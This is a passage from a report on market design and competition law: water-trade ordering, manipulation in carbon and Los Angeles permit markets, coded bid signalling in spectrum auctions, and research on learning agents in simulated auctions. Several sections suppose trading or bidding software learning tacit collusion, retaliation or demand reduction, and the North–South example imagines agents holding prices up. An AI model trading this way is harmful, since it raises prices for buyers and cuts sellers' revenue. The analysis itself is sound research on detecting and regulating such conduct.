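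Sharing by entitlement would give each recipient even less. The 31,523 ML offered in October 2025 was about 3% of the main class of entitlements in the largest Goulburn zone, so the owner of a 100 ML entitlement would have received a share of about 3 ML. It would also exclude traders who hold allocations but no entitlement. Both consultancies thought the method would probably break the Basin's rules against restricting trade to a particular class of person or creating new barriers to trade, and Ricardo rejected it at the first stage.

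The agencies took comments on the assessment until 14 June 2026. WaterNSW's *What we heard* reports that participants in an earlier consultation generally viewed random ordering favourably but thought it could be improved.

### Where speed still counts

First-in, first-served access is still used in several places. On 1 July 2026, Victoria used it for trade out of the Broken River system and for trade from New South Wales into Victoria, with automated processing. Victoria used it again on 19 August, when a reservoir spilled and about 1,160 ML of room for trade became available on the Broken.

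Unscheduled openings on the Goulburn and at Barmah still go to the first applicant. At Barmah, Victoria processes applications so much faster than New South Wales that almost all successful trades are between Victorian accounts. New South Wales traders can avoid this disadvantage by first moving their water to a Victorian account. The authorities could accumulate the trading capacity and release it in a random draw, but Frontier found that prices on the two sides are usually about the same when these openings occur. Because traders gain little from being first, Frontier thought the delay and extra work weren't justified.

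Victoria's latest audit of brokers, for the two years to mid-2025, covered compliance with the rules for the Broker Portal and the API. Since June 2026, users of My Water and the Broker Portal have had to enter an emailed code each time they log in. This security measure may also make it harder to leave a script running unattended on those websites.

The Murrumbidgee is the most important exception. Every opening there is unscheduled and brief, and is filled by the first applicants. Ricardo recommended random ordering, but WaterNSW has had a large funding cut and has no randomisation tool that it thinks the public would trust, so the change may have to wait. WaterNSW publishes the account balance every day, and traders can combine it with river forecasts to estimate when trade will open. A script could do this and have applications ready, much as GoFarm described in 2020.

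## Emissions permits: the record of market power and manipulation

A large permit trader can gain by moving the price, unlike an applicant at a water trade opening, who pays only a small fee and doesn't compete on price. The best-documented case of suspected manipulation is from Los Angeles, where the price of nitrogen-oxide permits rose about ninefold in 2000. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, has reported nothing comparable in the far larger EU carbon market.

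### Who trades EU allowances

Traders made about 4.7 million transactions in EU allowances in 2025, or roughly 19,000 per trading day. According to ESMA, investment firms and banks accounted for 63% of the volume, investment funds for 15%, and non-financial firms, including companies that need permits, for 22%.

Much of the financial firms' trading serves the companies that need permits. Banks and investment firms sell these companies futures, which fix the price of permits for later delivery. On an average day in 2025, non-financial firms were due to receive 368 million more permits than they had promised to deliver, while banks and investment firms had promised to deliver 423 million more than they were due to receive.

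Even among the non-financial firms, a small group does much of the trading. ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2025* (2025) counted 429 utilities and 47 commodity traders, which buy and resell raw materials for profit. In 2024 the commodity traders traded allowances for 849 million tonnes, compared with about a billion for the utilities.

ESMA's latest report gives no figure for the share of algorithmic trading. The most specific evidence is from 2023, when two of the three buyers with the most transactions were high-frequency trading firms (ESMA, 2024). That year, 39% of the volume on exchanges came from spread trades, in which a trader buys one contract and sells another at the same time, such as futures for December 2023 and December 2024. ESMA thought some of these trades might involve algorithms. But a power company also makes a spread trade when it postpones delivery by a year, so the 39% is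 not an estimate of algorithmic trading, let alone of trading by software that learns.

Large price movements have repeatedly raised suspicions of speculation. Allowance prices rose by about 150% in 2021 and reached a record €98.49 in February 2022. Jones (2022) reported that Poland and other countries wanted the EU to restrict speculators. The regulator ESMA concluded in *Emission allowances and associated derivatives* (2022) that prices seemed to have followed supply and demand. It also examined funds that buy and hold allowances, which could leave fewer for companies to buy, and found only a limited effect so far.

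The price fell 29% between January and March 2026, from €90 to €64. ESMA linked the fall to expectations about a coming review of the scheme and to conflict in the Middle East, which had raised energy prices. It again found no significant problem with the market's integrity.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody has cornered the market, because a corner requires a large position that would probably show up in the data. It is weaker evidence against tacit collusion. ESMA's report describes prices, trades and positions but doesn't estimate a competitive benchmark. Many accounts in the EU's permit registry also lack the standard company identifier that would let ESMA match them to trading records. ESMA has recommended making the identifier compulsory for trading accounts but says progress has been limited.

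### The Los Angeles price spike

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, known as RECLAIM, began in 1994. The Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator gave about 390 participants permits that each covered one pound of emissions in a particular year. Power plants and oil refineries received 56% of the nitrogen-oxide permits. The regulator reduced the total number of permits each year, but it had issued so many at the start that permits exceeded emissions until 1999.

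The market was thin. Researchers later counted 1,792 purchases of nitrogen-oxide permits for 1997 to 2001, all made between 1995 and mid-2001. The EU market handles about that many transactions in an hour. Buyers and sellers negotiated directly or went through one of two main brokers, and each deal had its own price.

Permits for 2000 sold for an average of $2.25 in 1999 and $21.11 in 2000. California's wholesale electricity prices also rose sharply in 2000, and several economists treated expensive permits as one of the causes. Kolstad and Wolak (2003) argued in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices* that some power companies willingly paid high prices for permits because this helped them justify high bids in the electricity market.

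The strategy depended on how California priced electricity. Every generator received the price of the most expensive bid needed to meet demand across the state, or across a large zone when power lines were congested. Los Angeles plants could therefore set the price for plants that needed no permits.

Suppose a company's Los Angeles plant produces 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) an hour and emits two pounds of nitrogen oxides per MWh. Its plants elsewhere produce another 1,000 MWh an hour. If the permit price rises from $2 to $21 a pound, the Los Angeles plant's costs rise by $38 per MWh. The company raises that plant's bid by the same amount, citing the permit price. If this bid sets the electricity price, the increase covers the Los Angeles plant's added costs, and the other plants earn an extra $38,000 an hour.

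A company with plants only in Los Angeles could also gain from expensive permits if some of its plants were cleaner than others. Emission rates there ranged from about 0.1 to more than 5 pounds per MWh, so expensive permits could raise the electricity price by much more than they raised a clean plant's costs.

The company here inflates its own apparent costs rather than raising its rivals' costs. This works only if it already has market power in electricity, because in a competitive market the Los Angeles plant would lose business to cheaper ones. In 2000 California's electricity imports fell to about half their level in the previous two years, which gave the remaining suppliers that power. They could have raised their bids without the permits, but the increase would have been harder to explain in public.

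### Strategy or scarcity

Kolstad and Wolak's most direct evidence is the difference in prices between buyers. Dynegy and Reliant, which owned plants both inside and outside the RECLAIM area, paid 21% to 27% more than other buyers for permits covering 2000 and 25% to 30% more for permits covering 2001. They paid about the same as other buyers for permits covering 1997 to 1999. Companies with plants only inside the area also seemed to pay more for the later permits, but after controlling for the year of purchase, the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference.

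That adjustment leaves an important gap because permit prices rose steeply during 2000. A company that bought mostly in the expensive months would seem to overpay even if it got the best price available each day. Power companies may well have bought mostly in those months, since they needed more permits as their plants ran harder. Comparing purchases made in the same week would be more convincing.

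The pattern of trading is also ambiguous. The average purchase fell from 134,000 permits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001, while prices varied more from one deal to the next. A company that wanted to cite a high price would buy as few permits as possible at that price. But a company short of permits might also buy in small lots because nobody was offering large ones.

The second line of evidence is the plants' electricity output. Kolstad and Wolak compared the hourly output of 92 generating units with a simulation of a competitive market in which owners counted permits as a full cost. Relative to the simulation, the output of Dynegy's and Reliant's Los Angeles units rose by 67 MWh an hour compared with 1998 and with other companies' units, even though expensive permits should have made plants in the area run less.

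Yet the two companies' units outside the area, which needed no permits, showed a rise of 47 MWh, so most of the change probably had another cause. Within the area, units with higher permit costs ran more than the simulation predicted, but a permit cost of $40 per MWh was associated with only about 2 MWh of extra output. Kolstad and Wolak acknowledge that some of these units may have had to run to keep the local grid stable.

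The third test uses the companies' bids to infer what they thought their costs were. A company that maximises its profit sets its price so that

(price − cost)/price = 1/e,

where e is the percentage of its sales that it would lose by raising its price by 1%. If the price is $100 and e is 4, the company must be acting as if its cost were $75. Kolstad and Wolak calculated this implied cost for each hour and checked how it changed with the cost of fuel and permits. An extra dollar of fuel cost raised it by about a dollar, as expected. An extra dollar of permit cost raised it by significantly less, which suggests that the companies didn't regard the permit price as a real cost.

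A more innocent explanation is that the market was thin. A permit costs its owner $21 to use only if the owner could otherwise sell it for $21. Kolstad and Wolak themselves think that anyone who tried to sell a large part of their permits in 2000 would have pushed the price back to its earlier level. Measurement may also explain part of the result, because the researchers had daily prices for gas but used monthly averages for permits, and imprecise prices tend to make a cost look less important than it was.

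Scarcity can explain the price spike itself without any strategic behavior. The surplus of permits ran out just as a fall in imports forced local plants to run harder. In about half of all summer hours, California's fossil-fuel plants produced at least 5,000 MWh in 1998 and 1999, and at least 10,000 MWh in 2000. Plant owners could not install pollution controls in time for a deadline a few months away, so many had to buy permits at almost any price.

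Scarcity probably caused most of the ninefold rise, and some companies may then have taken advantage of it. Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive". They suggest checking whether the power companies ended 2000 with unused permits, which scarcity would not easily explain. By mid-2001, RECLAIM had in effect stopped operating for power plants.

A trading agent could discover this strategy only if its owner rewarded it for the company's profit from electricity as well as permits. An agent rewarded only for buying permits cheaply would gain nothing by overpaying. The risk is therefore greatest where one program manages both permits and power sales, which a utility might otherwise consider sensible.

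### Dominant traders in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can distinguish the effects of strategy and scarcity on prices because the researcher knows every participant's costs. In Carlén's double-auction experiment on raising rivals' costs, permit prices ended up close to competitive levels. Another of his double-auction experiments simulated carbon trading among twelve countries, one of them a large buyer. Participants had fairly accurate information about overall demand, which should have helped the large buyer hold the price down, but prices and volumes moved to competitive levels.

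The economist Robert Godby got less reassuring results in markets with one dominant firm and several small ones. The dominant firm repeatedly manipulated the permit market. When it also dominated the market for the final product, permit trading could leave the group as a whole worse off than a ban on trading would.

A double auction therefore doesn't reliably restrain a dominant trader. It seems to work better when participants can keep adjusting their permit holdings while they sell their product, as they could in Carlén's version, because small traders can then refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one. This check on the dominant trader may be weaker if software trades for the small firms, because a learning agent will hold out only if it has learned that waiting brings better prices.

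RECLAIM had no such public auction to constrain its prices. Kolstad and Wolak blamed its separately negotiated deals, which let one buyer pay a high price without raising the price for others. They recommended regular, anonymous trading at a single market-clearing price.

### Limits on purchases, holdings and prices

California and Quebec sell carbon permits together in quarterly uniform-price auctions with sealed bids, much as Kolstad and Wolak recommended. If other bids would set the price at $30, a company that bids $60 for a few hundred permits still pays $30. To push the price up, it would have to outbid others for a large share of the sale.

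Purchase limits make that harder. Under California's rules as of 2025, most companies that need permits could buy up to 25% of those on sale at an auction, while traders with no emissions to cover could buy only 4%. Companies under common ownership share one limit, so a trader can't get around it by bidding through subsidiaries.

The 25% limit alone would do little in the EU, where the top three buyers in each auction took an average of 20% each in 2024. The 4% limit would have a much larger effect. Buyers without emissions of their own to cover bought 77% of the permits auctioned in 2025, according to ESMA. Under a 4% limit, at least 20 such buyers would be needed to purchase that share, and an average auction attracted only 24 bidders of any kind. The limit would reduce concentration, but many smaller companies rely on these buyers for their permits.

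California also limits how many permits a company can hold, which is a more direct defence against cornering. The limit for permits usable in the current year is

2.5 million + 2.5% × (annual budget − 25 million),

where the annual budget is the number of permits issued for the year. With a budget of 300 million, a company could hold about 9.4 million, or 3% of the total. Permits that a company has set aside to cover its own emissions can be exempt, since otherwise a large polluter might be unable to comply.

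In 2022, ESMA considered a similar limit on positions in permit derivatives and set out arguments for and against it but did not recommend it. It did recommend extending position management controls to exchanges where these contracts trade. These controls let an exchange ask a trader about a large position and, if necessary, order the trader to reduce it. They are more flexible than a fixed limit but depend on someone noticing the problem in time.

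Price limits reduce what a trader can gain from market power. In 2025 California's auctions had a minimum price of $25.87. The state also offered extra permits at a ceiling price of $94.92 to companies that needed them to comply. Both prices rise each year by 5% plus inflation.

In the earlier cornering example, the large firm gained almost €1,500 by selling its ten spare permits for nearly €200 each instead of €50. If the government sold extra permits at a ceiling price of €95, the gain would fall to at most €450. But every extra permit sold would allow emissions to exceed the original cap.

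A minimum price similarly limits how far colluding buyers can push the price down. If the competitive price would be $30, they can lower it by only about $4 before they reach the minimum. If it would be $70, the minimum gives the state little protection.

Price limits matter for another reason. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015), written by economists who had advised California's regulator, found that future emissions were very uncertain and that companies would cut them only modestly in response to any politically acceptable price. The price was therefore likely to end up at the floor or the ceiling. Between the two, the same weak response would let a trader move the price a long way by withholding a few permits.

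California also employs an independent monitor to look for suspicious bidding and trading. A monitor with only permit data might have missed the strategy suspected in RECLAIM, because a company that overpays for permits looks careless rather than manipulative. The motive is visible only in the company's electricity sales, which is one reason Kolstad and Wolak wanted regulators to design the permit and electricity markets together.

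### Learning agents in simulated permit markets

No simulation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether independent learning agents collude or manipulate prices while trading a capped stock of emissions permits. Two closely related studies address different questions.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (Welsh and Grover, 2025) examines credits that companies earn by investing in projects that cut or capture emissions. A company can use the credits to cover its own excess emissions or sell them. Welsh and Grover used Nash-DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method for finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no company can do better by changing only its own strategy. In simulations, companies that followed the resulting strategies saved a significant amount of money.

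The study is a poor test of collusion because its algorithm searches for an equilibrium on behalf of all the companies. Calvano and colleagues' agents, by contrast, each pursued their own profit and could drift towards high prices. Welsh and Grover's approach may be more useful for estimating a competitive benchmark, although a repeated market can have collusive equilibria too.

*EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) simulates power companies that learn separately, each treating the others as part of its surroundings. Their rewards depend on profit, while a simulated policy-maker learns to balance costs against emissions. The companies learn which investments to make under a carbon price, but they do not learn how to trade permits. The study acknowledges that such learning can lead to more than one equilibrium, so a simulation of permit trading would need many runs to establish how often agents settle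 on a collusive one.

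## Spectrum: signalling between bidders and the rules that answered it

The evidence of strategy was ambiguous in the Los Angeles permit market but clearer in the American spectrum auctions of the 1990s, where some bidders used the last three digits of their bids to send messages to rivals. Regulators have since changed the rules to stop such messages, and researchers have begun to test rule changes on learning agents.

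### How a simultaneous ascending auction works

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences in 1994. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe the format it used:

1. The FCC opens bidding on all the licences at once.
2. In each round, bidders can make an offer for any licence they are eligible to win. A new offer must beat the highest one so far by a minimum percentage, typically 5% to 15%.
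3. After the round, the FCC publishes every bid and the name of the bidder.
4. The auction ends when a round passes without a new bid on any licence. The highest bidders then pay what they bid.

This format suits tacit collusion. When there are few bidders, each can follow what the others do, and they can divide the separate licences among themselves. They can also retaliate in the next round instead of waiting years for the next sale.

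Suppose two operators want two identical licences, worth €100 million each to the first operator and €80 million each to the second. Bidding starts at €10 million each. If both operators bid for both licences, the price climbs to €80 million per licence and the first operator wins both, gaining €40 million. If each bids for only one licence, at €10 million, the first gains €90 million and the second €70 million, while the seller receives €20 million instead of €160 million. Economists call it demand reduction when a bidder asks for less than it wants in order to keep the price down.

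In a sale with hundreds of different licences, bidders also have to work out who gets which. Cramton and Schwartz believe bidders used the signals to do this.

### Market numbers in American bids

The auction ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and lasted 275 rounds. It offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 numbered local markets, to 153 registered bidders. Many bids ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a bidder could use a bid's last three digits to give a market's number at almost no cost.

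USWest and McLeod kept outbidding each other for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24. McLeod could see from the last three digits of USWest's bid that it was a response to the contest over Rochester, and had to bid $345,000 to retake Waterloo. After McLeod bid for Rochester once more, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa licence on which McLeod held the high bid, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

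Retaliation also worked without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast outbid NextWave in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. NextWave retook Harrisburg for $256,000 more than its earlier bid and let NorthCoast have Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for this pattern and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation by hand, 23 of them with coded digits. In 19 bouts, the bidder that retaliated won the licence it wanted within five rounds. The evidence is circumstantial, and they accept that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

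Signalling seemed to have little effect on the price of the licences directly involved. Cramton and Schwartz estimated that the licences won after successful signals sold for a total of $12 million to $18 million less than they otherwise would have, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But bidders retaliated only where competition had already pushed up the price. The estimate excludes any revenue lost on other licences because the threat of retaliation kept rivals away.

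Comparing bidders gives a larger effect. Six bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. For the two groups of licences open to firms of any size, they paid about $2.50 per resident, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Part of the gap is due to Sprint, which didn't signal and paid $6.16. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, the estimated prices are $3.06 and $4.41, a discount of 31%. (Cramton and Schwartz give 36%, apparently by dividing by the average of the two prices, and 25% in their conclusion.) The signallers may also have been better at finding cheap licences, so collusion may not explain the whole discount.

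In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against Mercury PCS for ending its bids with numbers that disclosed its bidding strategy. Mercury had started eight of the 37 bouts. AT&T used a coded bid once, early in the auction, and afterwards retaliated only with ordinary bids. It is harder to prove that an ordinary bid was meant as a message.

### An even split in Germany

Two German operators divided a national auction in three rounds. On 28 October 1999, the country's four mobile operators began bidding for ten nationwide blocks of spectrum, with a minimum price of DM1 million for each standard block. Observers expected the auction to last for days. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, give the highest bids:

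| Round | Blocks 1–5 | Blocks 6–9 | Block 10, a larger block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mannesmann, DM36.36 million each | Mannesmann, DM40 million each | Mannesmann, DM56 million |
| 2 | T-Mobil, DM40.01 million each | unchanged | unchanged |
| 3 | no new bids | no new bids | no new bids |

Mannesmann's odd opening price makes sense as a proposal to split the blocks. Adding 10% to DM36.36 million gives DM40 million, so T-Mobil could take the first five blocks at the same price per block that Mannesmann was offering for the rest. T-Mobil did so, and the two smaller operators, which already had spare spectrum, dropped out. The sale raised DM416 million.

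Grimm and colleagues argue that this wasn't even tacit collusion. In their model, each of two equal firms knows what the blocks are worth to the other, and each extra block is worth less than the one before. Each firm expects the other to defend five blocks, so bidding for a sixth would only raise the price of the five it can win. In a simplified version of the auction, an immediate even split is the only outcome in which neither firm relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out or a bid that could never help it.

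An activity rule made the split safer. Once a bidder bid for fewer blocks, it could not increase the number again. By bidding on only five blocks, T-Mobil gave up the right to compete for more, so Mannesmann could stop bidding without fear of a later challenge. The rule was meant to speed up the auction, but in this case it helped end it too soon.

If this argument is right, the low price was the one competition would have produced, because each firm did the best it could for itself in a single auction. This is plausible for two firms that each had about 40% of the mobile market and knew each other's needs. But the model starts after the smaller operators have left, so it doesn't include the opening bids that looked like a proposal. Grimm and colleagues had also advised one of the bidders. They mention no penalty for either firm.

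### What the new rules block

Regulators have responded to signalling mainly by limiting what bidders can express and what they can see:

| Rule | Tactic it blocks | What bidders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bid increments | coded digits and very large opening jumps | retaliate with ordinary bids |
| Hidden identities | punishing a particular rival | guess who is bidding |
| Activity requirement | watching rivals before starting to compete | reduce demand to show a willingness to stop |
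| Clock format | using a chosen price as a message | ask for less from the start |
| Ban on communication | agreeing on a split outside the auction | respond to one another's bids |

After the 1996–97 auction, the FCC made bidders choose from a menu of fixed increments. In a later auction, the menu had nine options and a bidder could raise a price by at most 90% in one round. Mannesmann would have needed at least six rounds to get from DM1 million to DM36 million under that limit.

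A clock auction leaves bidders almost no choice over price. The auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence, and bidders state how many they want. Where demand exceeds supply, the price rises for the next round. Canada used this format in 2023 to sell 4,099 licences to 20 bidders over 98 rounds. Bidders saw only the total demand for each product (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*).

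Hiding identities is much less effective in a thin market. If only two operators are seriously competing for a product, each can subtract its own demand from the total and see exactly what the other wants. Before another Canadian auction, the operator Eastlink objected that anonymity favours large national companies, because they already know more about their rivals. Publishing only whether demand exceeds supply would reveal less about rivals' demand, but it would also give bidders less information about what the licences are worth.

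The FCC still uses most of these protections. It scheduled Auction 113 for June 2026 to sell 200 licences, each with its own price clock (Federal Register, 2025). The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) told clients to expect strict activity, anti-collusion and limited-information rules. The FCC received just 19 applications, 14 of which were incomplete on first review.

For a much larger sale planned for April 2027, the FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-Band* (2026) proposes a clock phase for interchangeable blocks, then a phase that assigns exact frequencies. The proposal has sections on activity, acceptable bids, information and prohibited communications, but none specifically on automated bidding. The detailed rules may still restrict it.

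### Trying out rules on learning agents

A regulator can't easily try out a new rule in a real auction, because a mistake could cost billions. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) used learning agents to compare two ways of handling requests to drop licences in a clock auction. The auctioneer won't let demand fall below supply, since licences would then go unsold, so it may accept only some of the requests if several bidders ask to drop licences in the same round.

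Canada has processed bidders in random order, accepting as much of each bidder's request as possible before moving to the next. The alternative is to process individual licences in random order, so several bidders may each get part of what they asked for.

In the main experiment, two bidders were each bidding for three of four lower-quality licences, and could switch to a single better licence that had become cheaper per unit of spectrum. The activity rule required a bidder to drop two lower-quality licences before bidding for the better one. If both tried to switch, the auctioneer could accept only two drops in total. Under Canada's rule, one bidder switched and the other kept bidding for its three licences. Under the alternative rule, there was a two-thirds chance that each would drop one licence and neither could switch.

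The agents learned to avoid this trap. When each was uncertain enough about what the licences were worth to the other, they never tried to switch at the same time under the alternative rule. Auctions could then last longer and raise more money, although the winners valued their licences less in total. The revenue ranking was reversed in a simpler simulation of what economists call straightforward bidding, where bidders always ask for the best package at current prices.

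The ranking changed again when d'Eon and colleagues added a third bidder and another licence. Canada's rule led to longer auctions, higher revenue and more total value. The price also rose faster in this version, so the extra bidder may not be the only cause. The two-bidder results are well checked, since in 904 of 1,000 runs neither agent could have gained by changing its strategy. With three bidders, the researchers could complete this check for only 46 of 100 runs of the better algorithm.

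These simulations are useful for discovering that a rule has side effects, but they are weak evidence that a format is safe. Real auctions have more bidders and far more licences, and a small change to the simulation reversed the result. Jalili Shani and colleagues concluded in late 2025 that learning-based models still could not handle a realistic spectrum auction.

The experiment is even less informative about collusion, because the training discouraged it. In the better algorithm, agents practised against opponents that made a random choice 1% of the time, which disrupts any arrangement that depends on perfect coordination. A small extra reward also favoured straightforward bids. But in preliminary trials that limited the number of rounds and penalised everyone for reaching the limit, weak bidders learned to threaten to keep bidding to the limit, and stronger bidders gave up a licence.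 When the agents knew what the licences were worth to each other, auctions often ended after one round, much as the German auction ended after three.

A regulator worried about collusion would have to train agents without these safeguards, then force one to compete harder and see how the others respond, as researchers have done in the pricing games.

Jalili Shani and colleagues took a simpler approach, estimating what licences were worth to bidders in Canada's 2023 auction and then simulating the auction with straightforward bidders. The simulation closely matched who won what and underestimated revenue by only 6% to 10%. But the valuations came from the same auction's bids, and the simulated bidders could choose only packages that the real ones had requested. The match is therefore weak evidence of how bidders would react to new rules. Straightforward bidders also never reduce demand strategically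 or send signals, so the simulation can't be used to test whether a format encourages either.

Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the auctioneer instead. In a small test with one item, it learned to choose prices that reveal more about the bidders, and found the right price in an average of 1.65 rounds, compared with 1.85 for an established method. Fewer rounds would leave bidders less time to signal. But the simulated bidders reported their demand honestly, whereas real bidders might understate it to get lower prices.

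### Bidding software without practice

Software doesn't need experience of past auctions to find demand reduction. Zeroual, Akian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions*, calculated the best strategy for one bidder in an auction modelled on France's 2020 sale of 5G spectrum. Several members of the team work for Orange, the French mobile operator. If the bidder knows its rivals' demand, it should choose the number of blocks k that maximises

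V(k) − k × p(k),

where V(k) is the value of k blocks and p(k) is the lowest price at which the rivals leave k blocks free. It should then ask for that number throughout.

Suppose an auction offers three blocks, and a bidder values its first at €100 million, its second at €80 million and its third at €60 million. Its rivals reduce their combined demand to two blocks when the price per block reaches €20 million, to one at €55 million and to none at €90 million. If the bidder bids straightforwardly, asking for every block worth more to it than the current price, the auction ends at €60 million per block, and it wins two blocks and gains €60 million. If it asks for only one block from the start, the auction ends at €20 million per block and it gains €80 million. The seller then receives €60 million instead of €180 million, although nobody has sent a signal or threatened to retaliate. None of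 the rules in the table above prevents this.

Zeroual and colleagues also work out a strategy for a bidder that must estimate its rivals' demand, as bidders must in practice. *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints* (2023) describes a different program, which simulates many ways the auction might continue and explores some of them further. Both programs plan instead of learning from live sales. Researchers, including some at an operator, are actively studying bidding software, but this work doesn't show that anyone has let it bid without human approval. In 2024, d'Eon and colleagues expected no near-term interest in letting software bid this way, because the stakes were high and the opponents unfamiliar.

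A reinforcement-learning agent would get very little practice from live auctions. National sales take place every few years, often under different rules. Canada's 98 rounds would have given an agent many prices to observe but only one final profit to learn from. The FCC offered bidders a mock auction before Auction 113, but a single rehearsal adds little practice.

An agent would therefore have to train in simulation. The swapped-partner experiments with pricing agents suggest that separately trained bidders would struggle to coordinate through private signals. Demand reduction transfers more easily because it can be profitable even against a rival that bids straightforwardly, so it is probably the more likely way for simulation-trained bidders to hold down prices.

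Short-term leasing could give agents much more practice in live auctions. If operators bid every hour for temporary use of spectrum in 100 towns, they would take part in 876,000 auctions a year, about the number of rounds Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents needed to settle on high prices. To learn at that rate, an agent would have to apply what it learned in one town to the others. The same few operators would keep bidding against each other, so one could retaliate against another within an hour. The auction format would also matter, since simulated learning bidders settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

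## Competition and manipulation law when no person decides to collude

A regulator can stop bidders from putting coded messages in their bids, but two programs may learn to compete less aggressively without sending any. Whether this is illegal depends on the statute that applies. Some statutes require an agreement, some a large market share, some intent, and a few only an effect on the price.

One imagined case can illustrate all of them. Two companies, North and South, each receive 50 permits every quarter that they don't need and that expire when the quarter ends. As in the earlier example of the two irrigators, the price is €120 minus €1 for every permit sold. If the companies competed, each would sell 40 permits at €40. Their trading agents have learned to sell 30 each at €60, and to sell much more for a while if the other company sells more than 30. Compared with competition, each company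 earns €200 more a quarter and the buyers together lose €1,400. Each company built its own agent and told it only to maximise profit. The agents exchange no messages, and nobody at either company knows how they choose their orders.

### Why parallel conduct is usually lawful

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors doesn't by itself prove an agreement. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) extended this to the complaint that starts a lawsuit, which must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct that each firm could have chosen alone. Courts look for additional evidence, known as plus factors, such as secret meetings or behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting independently.

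North could earn more this quarter by selling 15 more permits, so its restraint looks like a plus factor, but its agent has reason to hold back because South's agent would retaliate. The threat of retaliation that would persuade an economist that the collusion is genuine also gives North an explanation for its conduct that doesn't depend on an agreement with South.

EU law is broader on paper. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The Court of Justice defines these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may adapt intelligently to their rivals' conduct, but they may not reduce uncertainty through direct or indirect contact. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible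 explanation. If two agents learned separately, that is a plausible explanation for their parallel prices.

Australian competition law long required a contract, arrangement or understanding. In *Apco v ACCC* (2005), a petrol retailer had received phone calls about coming price rises and had sometimes followed the rises. On appeal, the Federal Court found no understanding because the retailer had not committed itself to anything. In 2017, Parliament amended the Competition and Consumer Act to prohibit concerted practices that have the purpose or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. This makes it easier to act against one-sided disclosures between competitors, but North and South have disclosed nothing except their trades.

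Signals sent through the market can count as communication. In 1998 the US Department of Justice sued Mercury PCS and two other bidders over the coded bids in the spectrum auction of 1996–97, alleging that they had used the bids to reach agreements. The bidders settled. If North's agent learned to propose sales of 30 each by offering a single permit at €60.30, a court might see a similar message. Unlike in the Mercury case, though, no person would have chosen the digits or meant anything by them.

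The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control, so a firm can't avoid liability by blaming its software. This settles who is responsible for an unlawful agreement, but it doesn't make parallel learning by separate algorithms count as an agreement.

Much of the case for leaving parallel conduct alone comes from the American lawyer Donald Turner, who argued in 1962 that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets a price. This argument is weaker for software, because a court could order North to remove South's past behaviour from the agent's inputs. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that support collusion, instead of looking for an agreement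 between their owners.

Such an order might not be enough, because some simulated agents reached high prices without seeing their competitors' prices. Others charged high prices without punishing anyone, so a ban on learned retaliation would not have covered them.

### Dominance without an agreement

Laws against the abuse of market power don't require an agreement, but most of them target firms that exclude competitors. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolisation, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court stated that merely having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful. North and South have excluded nobody, and American courts have been reluctant to treat independent firms as a shared monopoly.

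Article 102 of the EU treaty fits better. It covers abuse by "one or more undertakings", and its examples include unfair prices and limiting production in ways that harm consumers. Two firms can be collectively dominant without an agreement if the market leads them to act as one. The EU courts ask whether each firm can observe the other, whether the threat of retaliation is credible and whether outsiders could undermine the arrangement. These tests are close to the economic conditions for tacit collusion, so evidence that the agents punish each other would help the regulator under Article 102. Abuse is also an objective concept, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended it.

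A German electricity case is a partial precedent. In 2008 the European Commission was concerned that E.ON, together with RWE and Vattenfall, dominated the German wholesale market and that E.ON might have withheld power-station capacity to raise prices. E.ON agreed to sell about 5,000 megawatts of capacity, and the Commission closed the case without finding an infringement. It therefore never had to establish what the price would have been without any withholding.

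A regulator pursuing North and South would have to do that and also show that their permits form a separate market. This is realistic in a small scheme near a surrender deadline, but hard to imagine for EU allowances, where billions of tonnes are traded every year.

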